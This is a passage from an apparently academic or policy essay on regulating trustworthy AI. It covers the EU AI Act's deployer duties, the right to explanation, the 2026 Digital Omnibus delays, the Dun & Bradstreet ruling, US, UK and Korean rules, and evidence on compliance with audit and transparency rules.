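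Article 26 also treats banks as having met their duty to monitor the system if they follow the governance rules in financial services law. This avoids duplication, but applicants' protection then depends on whether banking supervisors examine the model's effect on applicants or only on the bank's losses. Deployers in general must keep logs for at least six months, a minimum that is too short when a regulator investigates a refusal a year later. Banks must keep their logs with the records that financial law already requires.

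The bank can't escape these duties by having the officer sign every decision. The Commission's draft guidelines classify a system by its intended purpose, whether or not a human is involved (Kowalski, 2026, *AI Act*). This is sensible, because otherwise a bank could avoid the rules on human oversight by adding a human who oversaw very little.

Article 86 gives the applicant herself a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer if a decision based on a high-risk system's output significantly harms her. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right also applies when a person made the decision with the software's help. Because the right concerns the decision rather than the model, the bank would have to tell her that scores below 600 normally lead to refusal, which she could not learn from the list of points alone.

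Sometimes no single organisation can give the full explanation of a decision. *The right to explanation in the AI Act* (2025), a manual that the Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center wrote for an Austrian ministry, considers a credit agency that sells scores to a mobile phone company. It concludes that the agency probably owes the customer the explanation, because the agency is the one using the AI system. The customer may first have to ask the phone company where the score came from. The agency's explanation could also be incomplete, because the agency knows how it calculated the score but only the phone company knows how much the score counted in its decision.

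### Which duties the EU postponed

Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force a week before that deadline. It delayed the rules for stand-alone high-risk uses, such as credit scoring and hiring, until 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in products that already need outside safety certification, such as many medical devices, now apply from 2 August 2028. The hospital's risk score would probably be in this second group.

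The official reason for the delay is that technical standards, guidance and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were not ready. Data Protection Report (2026), a law blog, noted in July that most member states were not on track to set up their authorities by the August deadline. Makers who follow the official standards can presume that they comply with the law, so without standards each maker would have had to work out for itself what "sufficiently transparent" means. The delay is a setback for the sociotechnical view, but it also supports it, because the duties could not work without organisations to interpret and enforce them.

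The European Union exempts high-risk systems that are on the market before the new dates, unless their design later changes significantly. The bank could therefore keep using its present model for years, and the maker could keep selling it. Systems meant for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. The exemption spares companies from redesigning products that work, but it also gives them a reason to keep an old model when a better one is available.

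The Omnibus left other parts of the timetable in place. The bans on the most harmful practices have applied since February 2025, and the duties on makers of general-purpose models since August 2025. New transparency rules took effect on 2 August 2026. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that a chatbot's maker must ensure that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious, and that breaches can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Makers of existing systems had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated images, sound and text. These rules don't require the bank to explain to the loan applicant why it refused her, even though she must be able to know that its assistant is a machine.

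The European Union has weakened an existing duty on organisations to ensure that their staff know enough about AI. Organisations must now take measures to support staff in learning about it, but they need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge. The EU wanted to spare small firms a burden, which is understandable, since a bakery that uses a chatbot for emails has little need for a training programme, but the change also applies to a bank whose loan officers misread AI-generated scores.

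The amended text does not settle when the right to an explanation takes effect. The Omnibus postponed three sections of the Act's third chapter, but the right is in Article 86, in the ninth chapter. The reference site artificialintelligenceact.eu therefore dates the right from 2 August 2026, although it dates Article 13 from December 2027 or August 2028. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed. A bank could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain until December 2027. A credit applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the Act's list of uses, which includes credit scoring.

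She may not need Article 86, because it applies only where no other EU law provides the same right. The EU's new consumer credit directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, covers most personal loans of up to €100,000. If a lender uses automated processing to assess her, she can ask for a clear explanation, give her own view and request a review by a person. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives her further rights if the decision was fully automated.

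### An explanation the customer can follow

The EU Court of Justice ruled on those further rights in February 2025, in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated check by the credit agency found the customer's finances too weak. The customer asked the agency how it had reached this result. An Austrian court decided that the agency had not explained enough, but the authority responsible for enforcing that decision thought the agency had already done its duty, so the customer still had no explanation.

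The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The Court held that the agency must explain, in a concise and intelligible form, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step meets this requirement. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data about them would have changed the result.

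The bank could meet this standard by telling the loan applicant that she would have passed 600 with both average debt repayments and a clean payment record, but not with either alone. She can understand and act on this, and anyone with access to the model can check it.

The ruling covers both sides of interpretability. "Actually applied" requires the explanation to be faithful to the calculation, and whether it is "intelligible" depends on the customer. A plausible story that misdescribes the calculation is therefore not enough, and neither is a perfect printout of a neural network, which the customer could not understand.

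With a complicated model, though, many changes might have reversed the decision, and someone has to choose which to mention. A bank could truthfully tell the applicant that she would have succeeded with ten more years in her job, without mentioning the two late payments, which she might be able to show were recorded by mistake. The Court's suggestion doesn't prevent this, but a regulator could do so by requiring lenders to mention the smallest changes within the applicant's power, along with any fact she might want to dispute.

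The Court did not accept trade secrecy, a common objection from companies, as a general reason to refuse an explanation. A company that wants to withhold something must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's. This gives the customer a degree of institutional trust in place of the full details, because a body with no stake in the secret has examined it.

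The ruling is narrower than Article 86 because the GDPR right applies only to decisions made without meaningful human involvement. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that a score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it, so the right probably covers lenders whose staff always follow the score. If a loan officer weighs the case, the applicant must rely on the credit directive or Article 86 instead.

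### Washington, London and Seoul

American rules on federal use of AI place most duties on the agency that deploys the system. In March 2024 the White House budget office told agencies to test and monitor any AI that affects people's rights or safety. A memorandum of April 2025, under a new administration, replaced these rules. It kept much of their structure but dropped the duty to let people opt out in favour of a human where practicable. The memorandum covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it and train the staff who operate it. They must also offer the people affected a human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply or stop using the system, although an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement.

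A further memorandum, from December 2025, directs agencies that buy language models to require in their contracts that the models be truthful and ideologically neutral. Its title gives the aim as increasing public trust through "unbiased AI principles". The government treats trustworthiness here largely as a property of the model, whereas the April memorandum treats it as something an agency has to organise. A benefits office that bought a neutral model could still leave claimants with nobody to appeal to.

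Neither memorandum covers private banks, but since the 1970s, well before the current debate about explainable AI, American law has required lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit.

The United Kingdom has no general AI law and leaves most questions to existing regulators. Its government has instead tried to develop a market in AI assurance, meaning services that test whether a system deserves trust and report the result. A government roadmap of September 2025 considered several ways to ensure that these services are themselves reliable. It favoured building a profession, with a code of ethics, agreed skills and eventually some form of certification or registration. It also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods.

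The plan is close to what Knowles and Richards recommend, since it relies on experts the public never has to meet. Cost is a serious obstacle. Responsible AI UK's *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an academic white paper, reports that audits are expensive and need expertise that smaller organisations often lack. A small charity may have to accept the maker's word about the same kind of software that a large bank can pay to have thoroughly audited. The white paper also reports that firms have taken up the available toolkits unevenly, and it warns against assessments that become box-ticking.

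South Korea's AI Basic Act, whose full title refers to both developing AI and establishing a foundation for trust, took effect on 22 January 2026. It covers high-impact uses such as loan assessment, healthcare and hiring. Companies that develop AI systems for these uses, or offer services based on them, must manage the risks, arrange human oversight and plan how to explain the system's results and main criteria. People affected should be able to get a clear and meaningful explanation, as far as this is technically and reasonably possible. Fines can reach 30 million won (about $20,000), but the government said it would not impose them for at least the first year.

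Minbyun, an association of Korean lawyers, objected that the "users" the law protects are mainly organisations such as hospitals and financial companies, rather than the people they use AI on. The distinction could decide our loan case. In the EU, a bank that uses someone else's credit model is a deployer and owes the applicant an explanation. If Korean law treats the bank as a mere user, others owe it information.

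The model still matters when a rule requires explanation only as far as "technically possible", because a maker that chooses a model nobody can explain has less to explain. Rudin's proposal to restrict black boxes would remove that advantage, but neither the EU nor South Korea has adopted it.

### Acceptable risk and deserved trust

In an article first published in 2023, when the AI Act was still a draft, Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued that it conflates trustworthiness with acceptable risk. They reviewed research on trust in public-sector AI and concluded that trust depends on far more than the level of risk, including the institution that uses the system. In their view, the EU had adopted a simplistic idea of trust and was overselling what the law could do. They thought people might end up trusting AI more or less than it deserves.

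The final Act keeps the feature they criticised, because the maker of a high-risk system must reduce the system's risks until the maker itself judges the remaining risk acceptable. For credit scoring, the maker doesn't need an outside certifier to confirm this assessment, although the authorities can check it later.

Suppose a model wrongly refuses 400 of 10,000 reliable borrowers, or 4%, and the maker judges this acceptable. If 500 of the borrowers belong to a small minority and the model wrongly refuses 60 of them, the rate is 12% for the minority and 3.6% for everyone else. The bank may well accept the overall rate, since it loses only a little business, but members of the minority have good reason not to trust the model, and nobody asked them what rate they would accept. The Act requires makers to look for bias, so a careful maker would find this gap, but someone would still have to decide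 how large a gap to allow.

Defenders of the Act can reply that a law needs a threshold, because an inspector has to decide whether a company may sell a product, while trustworthiness is a matter of degree and varies from person to person. Governments license cars in the same way, without claiming that every driver deserves trust. The Act also does more than set a level of risk. It calls for logs, human oversight and explanations, which help people find out when the credit model is wrong, even though they don't make it more accurate.

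These replies justify the duties better than the word "trustworthy". The EU could call compliant systems "permitted" instead without changing any of the duties, and nobody would then have reason to mistake a legal minimum for a recommendation. The experiments by Kleizen and colleagues suggest that little would be lost, since telling people about safeguards barely affected their trust in government AI projects.

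### Is distrust a communication problem?

Critics also complain that governments treat public distrust as a failure of communication, assuming that the technology deserves trust and that people would give it if someone explained it better. Sociologists of science call this the deficit model, because it attributes distrust to a lack of knowledge. The sociologist Brian Wynne studied a case among sheep farmers in Cumbria, in northern England. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, radioactive rain fell on their hills, and government scientists said that restrictions on selling sheep would last three weeks, but they lasted for years. The farmers distrusted the scientists because they had seen them be confidently wrong and ignore what farmers knew about how sheep graze, not because the farmers were ignorant.

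In August 2020, after the pandemic had cancelled school exams in England, the exam regulator, Ofqual, calculated grades with a statistical formula and published a technical report of more than 300 pages on how it worked. Almost 40% of the grades were lower than the teachers' assessments. Students protested, and within days the government went back to the teachers' grades. Many of the protesters understood the formula well enough, and a clearer report would have made their objection easier to state. The formula relied on each school's past results, so a strong student at a weak school could lose a grade because of how earlier students had done.

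Governments tend to discuss trust as a way to get more people to use AI. One stated purpose of the European Union's AI Act is to promote "the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy AI", and the title of the American memorandum of April 2025 refers to "accelerating" federal use. The Austrian manual tells companies that good explanations can strengthen consumers' trust in them. They often do, but they can also justifiably reduce it. The loan applicant, for example, might trust the bank less after learning that her postcode lowered her score by 11 points.

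The complaint is unfair to much of the law, because a duty to keep logs or offer an appeal changes what an organisation does, whatever the public thinks. Missing information also causes some distrust and some misplaced trust. People can't use a right they don't know about, and most people in the survey by Gillespie and colleagues knew of no AI law or policy in their country.

A fairer test of the rules is whether public objections can alter or stop a project, and the results are mixed. The American memorandum directs agencies to consult the public about high-impact AI and take account of the answers. Under the AI Act, the bank has to tell the applicant that it uses AI and explain a harmful decision, but neither she nor other customers have a say in whether it uses the model. An employer has to inform workers' representatives before using a high-risk system at work. They can then object, but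 the Act itself gives them no veto.

### Have the rules changed what organisations do?

The main duties of the AI Act don't apply yet, so the best evidence comes from older, narrower rules. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit, publish the results and notify candidates. Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, where they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

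The other employers may not have broken the law, which covers only tools that largely replace or heavily influence a human decision. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools qualify, and one with a bad audit result may prefer to conclude that its tool isn't covered. But a candidate who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, has an exempt one or is ignoring the law, which defeats much of the purpose of publishing audits.

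Enforcement was also weak. In December 2025 the state comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported that the city department responsible for the law had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

British government departments were also slow to comply, even with a rule for government itself. Since February 2024, central departments have had to publish records of the algorithmic tools they use in decisions that affect the public. A parliamentary committee found that only 33 records existed by January 2025. There were fewer before the rule became compulsory, so it had some effect, but 33 is far below what one would expect from the whole of central government.

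Interviews suggest why organisations may comply only on paper. For *Trust and Transparency in AI*, McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 people in Ireland and the UK whose companies use AI in their core business. Ten said they had to have blind faith in other companies' compliance, 13 described a rush to introduce AI without properly considering the risks, and 11 complained of a lack of AI-specific standards. Two mentioned financial pressure on auditors to approve what they audit. Seven thought fines or orders to stop an activity helped at least somewhat, while five worried that fines were too low or ineffective. The researchers recruited interviewees through their own professional networks, so the results are evidence that these problems occur, but not of how common they are.

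Human oversight is especially easy to claim. According to an article from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, companies asked to prove that their overseers are competent often point to an organisation chart. A chart names the loan officer's manager but doesn't show whether the officer has ever overridden a score or what happened afterwards. In the IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the economist Johannes Walter warns that too many people see oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once a human oversees it.

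An inspector could ask for better evidence, such as how often officers disagree with the score, how often they turn out to be right, and whether anyone has suffered for it. If banks started recording this now, researchers could compare figures from before and after December 2027. The exempt older models could serve as a comparison group, though only a rough one, because banks that keep an old model probably differ in other ways from banks that buy a new one.
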